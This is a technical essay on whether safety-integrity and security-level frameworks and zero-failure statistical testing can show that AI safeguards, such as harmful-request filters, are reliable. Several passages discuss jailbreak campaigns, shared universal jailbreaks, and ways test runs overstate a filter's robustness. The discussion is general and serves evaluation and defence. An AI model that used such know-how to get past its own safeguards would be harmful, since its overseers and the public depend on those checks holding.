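The grade for this work is systematic capability, which runs from SC 1 to SC 4. IEC calls it "a measure of confidence" in its 2025 draft of the software part. The 2010 edition lists techniques for each stage of development and marks many as recommended or highly recommended at a given SIL. Developers have to justify leaving out a highly recommended technique.

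Test coverage is one example of how the demands grow with the SIL. At SIL 1 the 2010 edition recommends tests that run every statement in the program, and from SIL 2 it highly recommends them. From SIL 3 it highly recommends tests that take every branch, so that each "if" comes out both true and false. At SIL 4 the tests should also show that each condition in a compound decision can change the result by itself. If a valve closes when either the pressure or the temperature is too high, one test has to close it on pressure alone and another on temperature alone. The edition highly recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and check a program, only at SIL 4.

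Developers also have to apply the same technique more thoroughly as the level rises. Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, a chip maker's guide to the software part, describes a scale of rigour. The lowest grade is enough for SIL 1 and SIL 2, SIL 3 requires the next grade where there is one, and SIL 4 requires the most rigorous form available. The assessor also has to be more independent at higher levels. Another person in the same company may assess a SIL 1 function, but a separate organisation must assess a SIL 4 function.

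All this work should give the program 16 properties, including completeness, correctness, predictability, simplicity and the ability to be safely modified. According to Analog Devices, more than 200 requirements contribute to these properties, which are supposed to emerge if people follow the process, rather than be built in one by one.

Redundancy can raise the grade on this scale only to a limited extent. Two sufficiently independent components at SC 2 may together count as SC 3, but adding a third and a fourth doesn't raise the grade again.

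### The missing link to a failure rate

Critics object that nobody has measured how much any of these techniques changes the probability of failure. Nobody has shown, for example, that testing every branch reduces a program's PFD from 10⁻² to 10⁻³, or that using a separate assessor reduces it by another factor of ten. The techniques are also used together, so even if safeguards built to SIL 3 had a good record, we couldn't tell from it which techniques had helped.

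Even with complete reporting, it would take decades to find out whether software written to the SC 4 rules fails less often than software written to the SC 3 rules. Suppose 1,000 plants each have a shutdown function that faces one demand every ten years, and only software faults can defeat it. Together they face 100 demands a year. If the PFD is 10⁻³, there will be about one failure in ten years, and if it is 10⁻⁴, about one in a century.

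Defenders can use the same calculation. If failures are too rare to count, a plant that needs the software now has to rely on other evidence, and how the software was built is relevant. Configuration management, for example, stops a technician from installing last year's version by mistake, and it is worth doing even if nobody can say how many accidents it prevents. The levels then work as a rule for how much care to take, with more required where more people could die.

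This defence is much weaker for a filter that learned its behaviour from examples than for simple shutdown logic. Developers have little experience with such filters, and most of the mistakes are of a different kind. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance that a working group of British engineers wrote for the Institution of Engineering and Technology, describes the result as a gap. It explains that the methods used to build AI are so different from those in the safety standards that developers need other arguments to show that the AI is safe.

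### Early proposals for an AI SIL

One early approach was to treat a learned model's errors like random hardware failures. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that many machine-learning models are statistical models, so part of the failure probability that a SIL allows should be allocated to the model's wrong answers. For example, if a function may fail on one demand in 1,000 and the sensor and valve account for 4×10⁻⁴, the model could have the remaining 6×10⁻⁴.

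This accounting makes most sense when the inputs come from nature. A camera that detects obstacles on a railway line encounters fog, cattle and fallen trees at rates an engineer can estimate, and no one arranges them to fool the camera. With an AI safeguard, the model's share of the budget would depend on which prompts attackers choose.

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, compared the reliability of neural networks with what safety integrity levels require. Even on inputs like those in their training data, well-known image and speech recognition systems failed orders of magnitude more often than equipment that regulators certify for critical uses. Performance declined gradually as inputs became less familiar, so there was no sharp boundary that designers could use to exclude unreliable inputs. Lohn recommended testing more on unfamiliar inputs and designing systems to stay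 safe when their AI components fail.

Neither paper led to a SIL for models. Standards committees went on to sort AI by whether anyone knows how to assure it.

### TR 5469 and its three classes

The main result is TR 5469, a technical report that ISO and IEC published in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report offers guidance but sets no requirements.

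In class I, developers can build and review the AI under the existing safety standards. An example is a simple formula whose parameters an engineer chose by hand. In class II, the existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary reduction in risk. In class III, nobody knows of a set of methods that would achieve it.

One product can contain components of several classes. The libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic are ordinary code and can be class I, while the trained network running on them is more likely to be class II or III. A learned model can move into class I if people extract what it has learned and check it as engineering knowledge. TR 5469 treats this as the harder route to assurance, and warns that understanding a network's middle layers does not prove it safe if the other layers are still unexplained.

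A second scale, the usage level, describes what the AI does. The examples in the right-hand column below apply it to safeguards.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, with automatic decisions | A filter that blocks an answer |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without automatic decisions | A classifier that flags accounts for a human reviewer |
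| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model that writes training examples for the blocking filter |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A model that helps to program the reviewers' screen |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it | A sign-up check that reduces the number of attackers |
| D | Kept apart, with no effect on the safety function | An unrelated service on separate machines |

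Class III has no known method at any level from A1 to C. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by treating the filter as an extra and relying on other protection, because even a level C component needs a recognised method. At level D the existing standards apply to all three classes, because the AI is isolated. Levels A to C also exclude systems that keep learning while in use. If a developer retrains a filter every night and releases it as a new version, it might satisfy that rule, but the earlier tests were done on a different version.

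### Checking a filter in three stages

For AI that the existing standards don't fully cover, TR 5469 uses a three-stage realization principle, which divides the work into acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from people, and producing outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they want, the methods that should deliver them, and the criteria for accepting the result. They then combine the criteria into one argument that the risk is tolerable.

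For a filter, the first stage is collecting requests and labelling them harmful or harmless. A developer might require two chemists to agree on every label in the nerve-agent category. The second stage is training, where the criterion might be a maximum error on requests held back from the training set. In the third, the filter classifies live traffic, and the developer could require it to block any request it classifies with low confidence. Such criteria are useful and an outsider can inspect them, but it is hard to show that meeting them all produces a particular PFD.

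Four questions about the test data show where the process is difficult to apply. Does every hazard have data? Do the data include all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it? Are there enough examples, and are they diverse enough? Do the results stay the same when an input changes in ways that a person would consider unimportant? A developer can make real progress on the first three by listing hazards and collecting examples in many languages and formats, although attackers can also use unreasonable variations. The fourth nearly defines resistance to jailbreaks, because a person would often recognise a disguised request as one the filter had already blocked.

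Several of the verification problems that TR 5469 lists are worse for language models than for industrial AI.

A trained filter has no specification to check it against. Every line of the tank's shutdown code traces back to a written requirement. The filter has a policy document, but perhaps a million labelled examples determine what it does. If it lets through a request about a toxin, an engineer can't find the line that is wrong. The policy may also be vague, in which case even the safety function is poorly defined.

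Engineers normally design protective measures so that they don't interfere with each other, and verify each one alone. A trained model's behaviours can't be separated in this way, because new data that reduce one risk can affect the measures against another. For example, after teaching a chatbot to refuse a new kind of weapons question, a developer needs to retest its refusals of the earlier kinds.

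Code coverage provides very little evidence that a learned safeguard works. Conventional tests work well partly because a program's structure resembles the structure of the problem, which isn't true of most learned models. A single harmless prompt can run nearly every line of a neural network's code, so a tester could report 100% statement coverage within a minute and know almost nothing about which prompts get past the safeguard.

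Drift makes old results unreliable. The inputs may change, as when people start using new slang, or the right answer may change, as when a harmless-looking chemical turns out to have a dangerous use. Attackers also cause drift deliberately, by switching to inputs the filter has not yet seen.

An industrial engineer with an AI component that nobody can verify can put a simple, verified system around it. A learned controller can use any strategy to run a tank if a conventional safety computer monitors the pressure and closes the valve at a fixed limit. TR 5469 describes several versions of this approach, including switching to a conventional controller and confining the AI to a safe range of outputs. It also warns that a crude limit can make the AI pointless, because the combined system ends up behaving like the limiter.

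No sensor as simple as a pressure gauge can detect harmful text. A list of banned words is easy to verify, but it would block chemistry homework and miss a request in code. Judging whether a paragraph helps someone make a weapon requires an understanding of chemistry and language, which at present means using another learned model, with the same verification problems. Developers can use conventional code only for narrow safeguards, such as limiting the length of answers or keeping a model from reaching a laboratory's ordering system.

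### What the third edition of IEC 61508 covers

IEC 61508 had no usable content on AI, and at one stage of the current revision there was no plan to add any, according to *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from KAN, the German commission on occupational safety and standards. The draft third edition goes a little further, using the classes from TR 5469 and calling them software technology classes.

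The February 2025 draft of Part 1, which contains the general requirements, applies to class I, and to class II if the developer meets the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. Class III appears only in a note, where IEC allows the SIL concept for hardware that runs software of any class. The processors in a data centre could therefore have a SIL even though the model running on them could not.

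A week later IEC circulated a draft of Part 3, the software part, which lists class III alongside class II with no condition on either. But according to its foreword, the draft addresses AI only by referring to outside guidance, and the guidance in TR 5469 is that no suitable methods for class III are known. The two drafts differ on whether class III is covered, and neither explains how a class III system could comply.

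IEC's published summaries of the texts that went to the vote in November 2026 don't settle the matter. The Part 1 summary doesn't name the classes the standard covers. The Part 3 summary lists ten technical changes but doesn't mention AI.

The class II route depends on TS 22440, which has progressed more slowly. The planned German edition of its first part, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, is to contain requirements for processes, methods and architectures. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, gives example applications and was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. According to a summary of the proposal from BSI, the British standards body, the series covers all types of AI and discusses in general terms how security threats affect safety.

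Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at a German sensor company, wrote *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* to a safety mailing list as the working group was about to meet in Sydney. Kindermann expected that anyone defending the use of AI in a safety system today would have to explain why they took the risk, but added that engineers might one day have to justify leaving AI out.

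### Where a language-model filter belongs

The definition of class II refers to the necessary risk reduction, so a safeguard's class depends on its target as well as its technology. Suppose a developer trains a small filter to recognise questions about nerve agents, and wants it to stop nine out of ten people who ask out of curiosity. That filter is plausibly class II, because the hazard is narrow, the developer can freeze and label each version, and curious people mostly phrase their questions in ways that a good data set can cover.

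If the target is instead one failure in 1,000 campaigns by people who rewrite their prompts until something works, the same filter falls into class III, because no known method of training or inspection gives a reason to expect that failure rate. A trained refusal is a clearer example of class III, since it is spread through a general-purpose model whose other behaviour changes with every round of training.

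Developers can use additional methods, such as training on known attacks, paying people to find new ones, and watching for misuse. These surely help, and TR 5469 suggests training on attacks. But class II requires enough risk reduction to meet the target, and so far the evidence from these methods is mostly that particular attacks no longer work. TR 5469 mentions two published defences against manipulated inputs, MagNet and Defense-GAN, that later turned out to fail in some scenarios. It also notes that attacks developed on one model often work on others, which weakens the case for using several models as backups for each other.

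Process evidence is much stronger for the conventional software around the filter. Ordinary code decides whether a request goes to the filter, what happens if the filter crashes or takes too long, and whether a "block" verdict stops the answer. This code has a clear specification, and developers can review it, test its branches and control its versions as they would in a refinery. If someone adds a new way of reaching the model and forgets to connect it to the filter, the filter can't block requests that arrive that way. An assessor could reasonably award this part of the safeguard a systematic capability. That wouldn't give the safeguard a SIL, because a SIL belongs to a complete safety function, and IEC makes clear in the draft of Part 1 that the standard provides no final SIL statement for a part of one.

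### Deliberate attack and security levels

IEC 61508 leaves protection against attackers to security standards, mainly the IEC 62443 and ISO/IEC 27000 series. If engineers find a foreseeable security risk, IEC considers it essential that they protect against it in every relevant phase of the system's life, but it doesn't specify the precautions. Security also isn't one of the 16 software properties.

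The division works for a chemical plant because the safety function has to respond to faults, such as a stuck valve that raises the pressure, whether or not anyone attacks the plant. Sabotage is an additional way to disable the function, so a separate team can deal with it. For an AI safeguard, the attack is itself the demand it has to respond to. If deliberate misuse is left out, only the easy demands remain, such as a curious teenager's question or a chemistry student's accident.

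TR 5469 is more relevant because it separates two kinds of malicious input. The first kind breaks the software, for example by overflowing its memory, and conventional security standards deal with it. The second kind, which includes jailbreaks, makes a model compute the wrong output while the software runs correctly. The report considers existing standards and best practice insufficient for this second kind. It describes countermeasures, but controlling malevolent action itself is outside its scope. It even allows developers to omit protection in some cases where the only possible victims are the attackers themselves, but when a chatbot gives dangerous help, the victims are mostly other people.

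IEC 62443, the series on the security of industrial control systems, has four levels that resemble SILs but are based on how capable an attacker the system should resist.

| Security level | What the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | Deliberate attack by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Deliberate attack by sophisticated means, with moderate resources, specialised skills and moderate motivation |
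| 4 | Deliberate attack by sophisticated means, with extensive resources, specialised skills and high motivation |

An engineer divides a plant into zones, sets a target security level for each, and chooses equipment capable of meeting it. Equipment qualifies for a level mainly by having the required features, such as sufficiently strong passwords and encrypted connections. The levels are not based on probabilities, so security level 3 does not mean that a level 3 attacker fails 99.9% of the time.

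This scale suits safeguards better than the SIL table in one respect, because it starts with the attacker. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who has $30,000 and a few weeks, would be around level 2. The Frontier Model Forum's proposed scale grades the jailbreak instead, which is useful once someone has found one.

However, attackers can share what they find, which makes the levels less distinct. It might take a level 4 team to discover a universal jailbreak, but once it is on a forum, a level 2 attacker can paste it into a chat window. Hacking tools spread the same way, but most industrial plants don't let anyone with a web browser open an account. A claim of resistance to level 2 attackers therefore has to cover published techniques.

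A security level could supply the missing description of the attacker in a failure claim, as in "level 2 attackers succeed in fewer than one campaign in 1,000". But developers can't get the one-in-1,000 figure by inspecting how the filter was built.

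## What failure-free tests can prove: the statistical theory

If nobody can infer a filter's failure rate from how it was built, the alternative is to run the filter and count its failures. In statistical testing, the test cases are drawn at random from the operational profile. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, describes this as the only kind of testing that supports direct estimates of reliability. Ordinary testing looks for faults, and a developer who has found and fixed a hundred of them still doesn't know how often the program will fail.

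### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a filter fails on a share p of demands, and a tester draws n demands independently from the operational profile. The filter handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10⁻³, the filter has a 90% chance of passing 100 tests without a failure, so such a run is very weak evidence that p is lower than 10⁻³. The chance falls to 37% for 1,000 tests and 5% for 3,000.

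To claim with confidence 1 − α that the PFD is below p, the tester needs a run so long that (1 − p)ⁿ is no more than α. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence α is 0.05, and a PFD of 10⁻³ takes 2,995 clean tests. When p is small, the answer is close to 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. Annex D in Part 7 of IEC 61508 gives rounded figures, which Ladkin's *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reproduces:

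| PFD below | SIL band reached (low demand) | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 1 | 30 | 46 |
| 10⁻² | 2 | 300 | 460 |
| 10⁻³ | 3 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

For software that runs continuously, the annex uses the same multiples, measured in hours. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ an hour at 95% confidence takes 3×10⁸ hours of operation without a failure, or about 34,000 years.

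The 95% describes the test procedure, which a filter with a PFD of 10⁻³ or worse would pass at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a filter which passed has a PFD below 10⁻³. If a laboratory tested a hundred filters that all had a PFD of 10⁻³, about five would pass, and every pass would be a mistake.

A test can also allow for failures. If it allows one, the tester needs enough demands to bring the chance of seeing at most one failure, (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, down to 5%. For a PFD of 10⁻³ that takes about 4,740 demands, roughly 1,750 more than a failure-free test. At 99% confidence, Strigini and Littlewood's table lists 4,602 demands with no failures, 6,635 with one and 18,778 with nine.

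The tester has to fix the number of allowed failures in advance. Someone who plans on 2,995 clean tests, sees one failure, and then extends the run to 4,740 gives a bad filter two chances to pass. A filter with a PFD of exactly 10⁻³ passes this procedure about 7.6% of the time, so the confidence is no longer 95%.

### Ladkin's urn

A probability of software failure describes uncertainty about when a program will meet circumstances that make it fail, since nobody knows in advance which circumstances those are or when they will come up. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) make this argument in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They are answering software experts who held about thirty years earlier that a probability of failure was meaningless because programs fail "systematically" rather than by chance.

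Ladkin illustrates the reply with an urn. It holds a ball for every run of a program, labelled with the input and coloured white if the program met its specification or black if it didn't. The colours are fixed, so an input that fails once fails every time. Only the draw is random. If somebody draws a ball at random, notes its colour, puts it back and stirs before drawing again, the PFD is the share of black balls, and the calculation above applies to the sequence of draws.

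The urn model applies only under certain conditions. The balls must match real use, so an input that makes up 2% of real demands must be on 2% of the balls. Each run must start from the same initial state, because a program that retains data from the previous run may have a different chance of failing on the next one. The share of black balls must stay constant, which rules out changing the program halfway through. Somebody must also notice every black ball. In Ladkin's example, a blind person draws from an urn of white balls and guesses the colours. About half the guesses will be "black" even though every ball is white, so they provide no information about the urn.

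This picture still largely holds when a chatbot's answers are random. Each prompt gets several balls, some white and some black, in proportion to how often its answer is a failure. Ladkin warns that tracing every random step inside a program would soon become impractical, but a tester who looks only at final outcomes doesn't need to trace those steps.

Attackers are a much bigger problem because they don't choose inputs at random. They search for one that gets past the filter, and once they find it they can share it with others. So the reply to the old objection supports a PFD for a safeguard only if the claim specifies the attackers and their methods.

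### What a broken condition costs an AI filter

If a developer sends 30,000 harmful prompts to a filter and records no failures, the test in theory supports a PFD below 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence.

Suppose one real attack in a thousand is of a kind that the test set doesn't include, such as requests in a language the testers forgot. The tests provide no information about those attacks, and the filter might fail on all of them. If the tests had supported a PFD of 10⁻⁴, the true PFD could then be as high as 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻³, which is eleven times the claimed figure. Strigini and Littlewood point out that a small error in the operational profile hardly matters to a claim of 10⁻³ but would invalidate a claim of 10⁻⁶. They add that, in theory, a wrong profile can put the estimate anywhere between 0 and 1. Standard statistical checks, such as the chi-squared test, can show whether the test cases follow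 the profile that the tester wrote down, but not whether real users follow it.

For a chatbot, the initial state includes the earlier turns of the conversation and possibly the history of the account. A prompt that fails in a fresh conversation may succeed after twenty harmless messages. For problems of this kind, Strigini and Littlewood propose lengthening the test run until successive runs are independent in operation, for example by testing a whole space mission instead of a single manoeuvre. For a safeguard, this is another reason to count campaigns rather than individual prompts. Doing so requires much more testing, because 3,000 campaigns of 1,000 prompts each take three million prompts and support a claim of only 10⁻³ for the probability of failure per campaign.

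Independence also fails when the prompts resemble each other. Hardly anyone writes 30,000 unrelated prompts. A tester is more likely to write 300 templates and have a program fill each one in 100 ways, and a filter that stops one version will probably stop the other 99. Strigini and Littlewood warn that positive correlation among test outcomes makes the estimated PFD too optimistic. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for clustered samples:

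effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the size of a cluster and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. With clusters of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so 30,000 prompts are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones. They support a PFD of about 1.1×10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴. The correction was developed for averages and is only a rough guide for a run with no failures.

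It is also very sensitive to ρ. With a correlation of 0.01, the same prompts count as about 15,000 independent ones, and if every template succeeds or fails as a whole, they count as only 300. The developer can't tell from a clean run which of these applies, because when every outcome is the same there is no variation to measure. The developer has to estimate the correlation from an earlier test in which some prompts got through, perhaps against a weaker version of the filter.

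The oracle, which judges whether each test failed, can also miss failures. If it catches a share O of real failures (its coverage), the tester sees failures at a rate of O × PFD, and a clean run limits only that product. With an oracle that misses half of all failures, 30,000 clean tests support a PFD limit of 2×10⁻⁴, and supporting 10⁻⁴ takes 60,000. A developer can measure coverage by planting answers already known to be harmful. By the zero-failure formula, an oracle that catches 59 out of 59 has a coverage above 95%, with 95% confidence. But the planted answers have to resemble the failures that the test might produce, because an oracle that recognises dangerous instructions in plain English may miss them in computer code.

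After accounting for both the clustering and the judge that misses half the failures, the 30,000 prompts support a PFD of about 2.2×10⁻³, 22 times the nominal figure. More prompts from the same templates would barely lower the supported PFD.

### Testing hard cases more often

Most random tests of a good filter are wasted on demands it handles easily. Testers can save effort with importance sampling, which means testing more of the difficult demands and then correcting the estimate for their overrepresentation.

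Strigini and Littlewood work an example. One group of inputs makes up 1% of real demands, the program fails on a tenth of them, and it never fails on anything else, so its PFD is 10⁻³. A tester who runs 1,000 cases in realistic proportions will try only ten from the difficult group. The chance of seeing no failure at all is 35%, and the chance of seeing two or more is 26%, so the estimate is likely to be well off in one direction or the other. If the tester takes 100 cases from the difficult group instead, about ten will fail. The estimate is then a weighted sum over the groups:

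estimated PFD = Σ wᵢ × (failures in group i / tests in group i)

where wᵢ is the group's share of real demands. Ten failures in 100 tests, times a weight of 0.01, gives the correct 10⁻³, and with far less scatter.

The method depends on knowing the weights. If the difficult group is really 5% of demands, the true PFD is five times the estimate. The method also improves an upper limit much less than it improves an estimate. In the example, the tester has 900 clean tests for the other 99% of demands, and by the zero-failure formula can't rule out a failure rate of 0.33% there. To get the limit for the whole program down to 10⁻³, the tester would still need roughly 3,000 tests on the easy group, or some other reason to believe that group is easy. Strigini and Littlewood warn that a wrong guess about where the failures are can do more harm than good. If a product has to pass without any failures,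 they think it may well be best to leave the profile unchanged.

Developers of AI safeguards have plenty of hard cases, because people who test filters try the attacks most likely to work. But they don't know how often each kind of attack occurs in real use, which they need to weight the results. Those frequencies can shift as soon as somebody posts a jailbreak online, so a single reweighted PFD would be out of date almost at once.

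Publishing the failure rate for each method of attack would be more useful. Anyone could then apply their own weights, and the rates would stay valid when attackers switched between tested methods. The highest rate is also an upper limit on the overall failure rate for any mixture of the tested methods, whatever the weights. The weighted sum has to leave out untested methods because they have no measured rate.

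### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian statistics takes into account what the assessor knew before the test, which the zero-failure formula leaves out. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the PFD. Each clean test multiplies the weight on a value p by 1 − p, which shifts belief away from the high values. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, gives the probability that the PFD lies below a given value, which is how most people misinterpret classical confidence.

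An assessor who considers every PFD from 0 to 1 equally likely before testing gets almost the same answers as the classical formula. Strigini and Littlewood use this uniform prior to calculate that 99% confidence in a PFD below 10⁻³ requires 4,602 failure-free tests, while the classical formula requires 4,603. The uniform prior is rather pessimistic, although it is often called an "ignorance" prior. It gives the filter only a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a PFD below 10⁻³, and an even chance of failing on more than half of all demands.

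The Bayesian method can also predict. With the uniform prior, the chance that the next m demands all succeed after n clean tests is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 4,602 failure-free tests, the chance of no failure in the next 46 demands is 99%, and in the next 1,000 it is 82%. If 10,000 campaigns arrive in a year, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of a year without a failure is about 32%. Strigini and Littlewood consider it dangerous to treat a limit that holds with 99% confidence as the true PFD, because the remaining 1% covers everything from 0.001 up to a PFD of 1. They would prefer customers to state the requirement as a prediction, particularly for critical systems.

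### After a failure and a fix

When a test fails, developers usually want to repair the fault and continue testing. The repaired program is a different program, so does the evidence from earlier tests still apply to it?

One answer is to discard the test evidence from before the change and start again from zero. Strigini and Littlewood report that some assessors in the nuclear industry do this after every change, since a change may introduce new faults. This rule is less strict than it sounds, because the developer can try as many times as they like. Suppose a filter has a PFD of 10⁻³ and none of the repairs improves it. Each attempt at 3,000 clean tests has a 5% chance of success, so after fourteen attempts the developer is more likely than not to have passed at least once.

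Littlewood and Wright proposed a more conservative rule in 1997, which Salako and Muhammad explain and extend in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025). The assessor keeps the whole record, counts the failure, and assumes that the repair changed nothing. With a uniform prior, showing a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands takes 4,602 tests if none fails, 9,229 in total if one fails, and 13,855 if two fail. Starting again after one failure would take at most 9,204 tests in total, even if the failure came on the last test of the first run, so the new rule is always stricter for this goal.

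Counting the old failures is conservative only if the repair did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time afterwards. This matters more for a trained filter, whose behaviours can't be repaired one at a time. A cautious developer would count the old failures and also put the retrained version through a full failure-free test run. A company that retrains its filter every day would have to complete each version's run within 24 hours.

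### The most pessimistic prior that fits

A prior could include evidence from the development process, which may be most of the evidence for a new product. But a prior has to be a full probability distribution over the possible values of the PFD. An engineer may be able to defend "I'm 99% sure that the PFD is below 0.0005", but would struggle to defend a whole distribution. Two engineers who agree on the 99% could choose very different distributions, and they would then get different answers from the same failure-free test.

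Bishop and colleagues found a way round this that later work calls conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend. The method then finds the prior that gives the worst result among all those consistent with the statement. This prior isn't meant to represent anyone's opinion, but a regulator who accepts the statement must also accept the result, because no other prior consistent with the statement gives a worse one.

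In the example, the assessor is 99% sure that the PFD is no higher than 0.0005. Before any tests, the worst case puts 99% probability on a PFD of exactly 0.0005 and 1% on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01, or about 0.0105, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. To claim a failure probability of 10⁻³ without testing, the assessor would have to be 99.91% sure that the PFD is below 10⁻⁴.

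Tests change this quickly. A single success rules out a system that always fails, so in the worst case the 1% sits at a lower PFD, one high enough to add meaningfully to the risk but low enough that the system could plausibly have passed every test so far. After 50 tests without a failure, that PFD is about 2%, and the chance of failure on the next demand is at most 0.00057.

The method also works for a much less confident assessor. Someone who gives even odds that a filter's PFD is no higher than 0.001 has to assume a failure probability of about 0.5 before testing. Under Bishop and colleagues' equations, that falls to 0.0019 after 300 failure-free tests and 0.0011 after 3,000. No number of tests can bring it below 0.001, because in the worst case half of the assessor's prior probability lies at exactly 0.001 and the rest lies above it.

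Bishop and colleagues agree that most experts would find this limit too pessimistic. They remove it by letting the assessor assign some probability, however small, to the system having no faults. Enough failure-free tests then bring the figure arbitrarily close to zero. An engineer might reasonably assign such a probability to a short program with a formal proof, but doing so isn't believable for a filter that learned from examples. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, make the same judgement about self-driving cars, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task.

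Salako and Muhammad solved a more general version, in which the assessor gives probabilities for several ranges of the PFD and the test may include failures. The worst prior always puts all the probability in each range on a single value. Their comparison with Littlewood and Wright shows how many more tests can be needed when the prior is less detailed. They took the uniform prior and kept only the probabilities that the PFD is below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. For a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands, an assessor needs 4,602 failure-free tests with the complete prior and 46,861 with only those three probabilities. If one failure occurs during testing, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320.

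If an assessor has given probabilities for only two ranges and a single test fails, the guaranteed chance of future success is zero, however many other tests succeeded. Salako and Muhammad defend this result on the grounds that the assessor has said too little to rule out a terrible system, and the method merely makes that visible.

The most conservative prior for the next demand may not be the most conservative for the next thousand, so an assessor can't calculate a cautious PFD and compound it over a year's demands to get a cautious annual forecast. For AI, the harder problem is justifying the assessor's prior confidence. If no known way of building a filter gives a reason to expect a PFD of 10⁻³, an assessor who claims to be 90% sure of it is guessing, and the calculation will give the same result as if the claim were well founded.

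### When a clean run becomes suspicious

All of these results still assume that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens if the assessor is only fairly sure that they are.

The model has two unknowns, the PFD and the probability λ that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. If λ equals the PFD, the tests are independent. If λ is higher, failures and successes both come in clusters. When λ is 1, every test has the same outcome as the first. A system with a PFD just above 10⁻⁴ then has about a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are.

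The example is a nuclear protection system that needs a PFD below 10⁻⁴. The assessor allows a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated, and the method again uses the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence at first grows much as it would if the tests were independent, but then it peaks and falls back towards zero.

More successes can, counterintuitively, reduce confidence because a very long run without failure suggests that the tests are not independent. Even a system with a low PFD will eventually fail if the tests are independent, so such a run is unlikely even for a good system. It is unsurprising if the tests are all effectively the same test. As the run grows, this lack of independence becomes the better explanation, even if it was initially given only a 5% probability. The worst case assigns that 5% to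 systems that miss the target, so confidence that the system meets the target falls.

The companion paper adds two qualifications. If the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults, confidence no longer collapses, because a perfect system would also produce an endless run without failures. With a 70% probability of perfection and a 5% probability of correlation, confidence levels off at about 93%. A few isolated failures can also leave the assessor more confident than no failures would, because they show that the tests can have different outcomes.

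A hundred thousand clean results in a test of an AI filter may mean that the filter is excellent, that the program writing the prompts kept producing the same weak attack, or that the judge had crashed and was marking everything as safe. Salako and Zhao make the assessor responsible for ruling out problems that "masquerade" as failure-free operation. One simple check is to send the same prompts to the model with its safeguards switched off. If it answers most of them harmfully and the judge flags those answers, the attacks and the judge both work. The check can't show that the attacks differ enough from each other to count as separate tests.

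### How far testing can go

In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini asked whether anyone could show that a computer meets requirements such as the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

If a system has run for t hours without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge can give only even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. Reaching even odds for 10⁹ hours therefore requires 10⁹ hours of failure-free observation, or about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs can replace the observation, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor who sees 1,000 failure-free hours and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their solutions, the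 assessor must believe before the test that the system has a 46% chance of lasting that long.

A development method's good record doesn't supply the missing evidence. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the eleventh will succeed is 11/12, or about 92%. Finding and fixing faults during testing improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not, in Littlewood and Strigini's view, by the several orders of magnitude required. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year in a paper on the infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software.

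Engineers have often dealt with this by not stating a failure probability for software. The aviation guidance of the time specified good development practice instead, because no available method could support a number. Another approach is to design the whole plant so that no single program has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidance took this approach by not allowing safety-critical software to be credited with a PFD better than 10⁻⁴.

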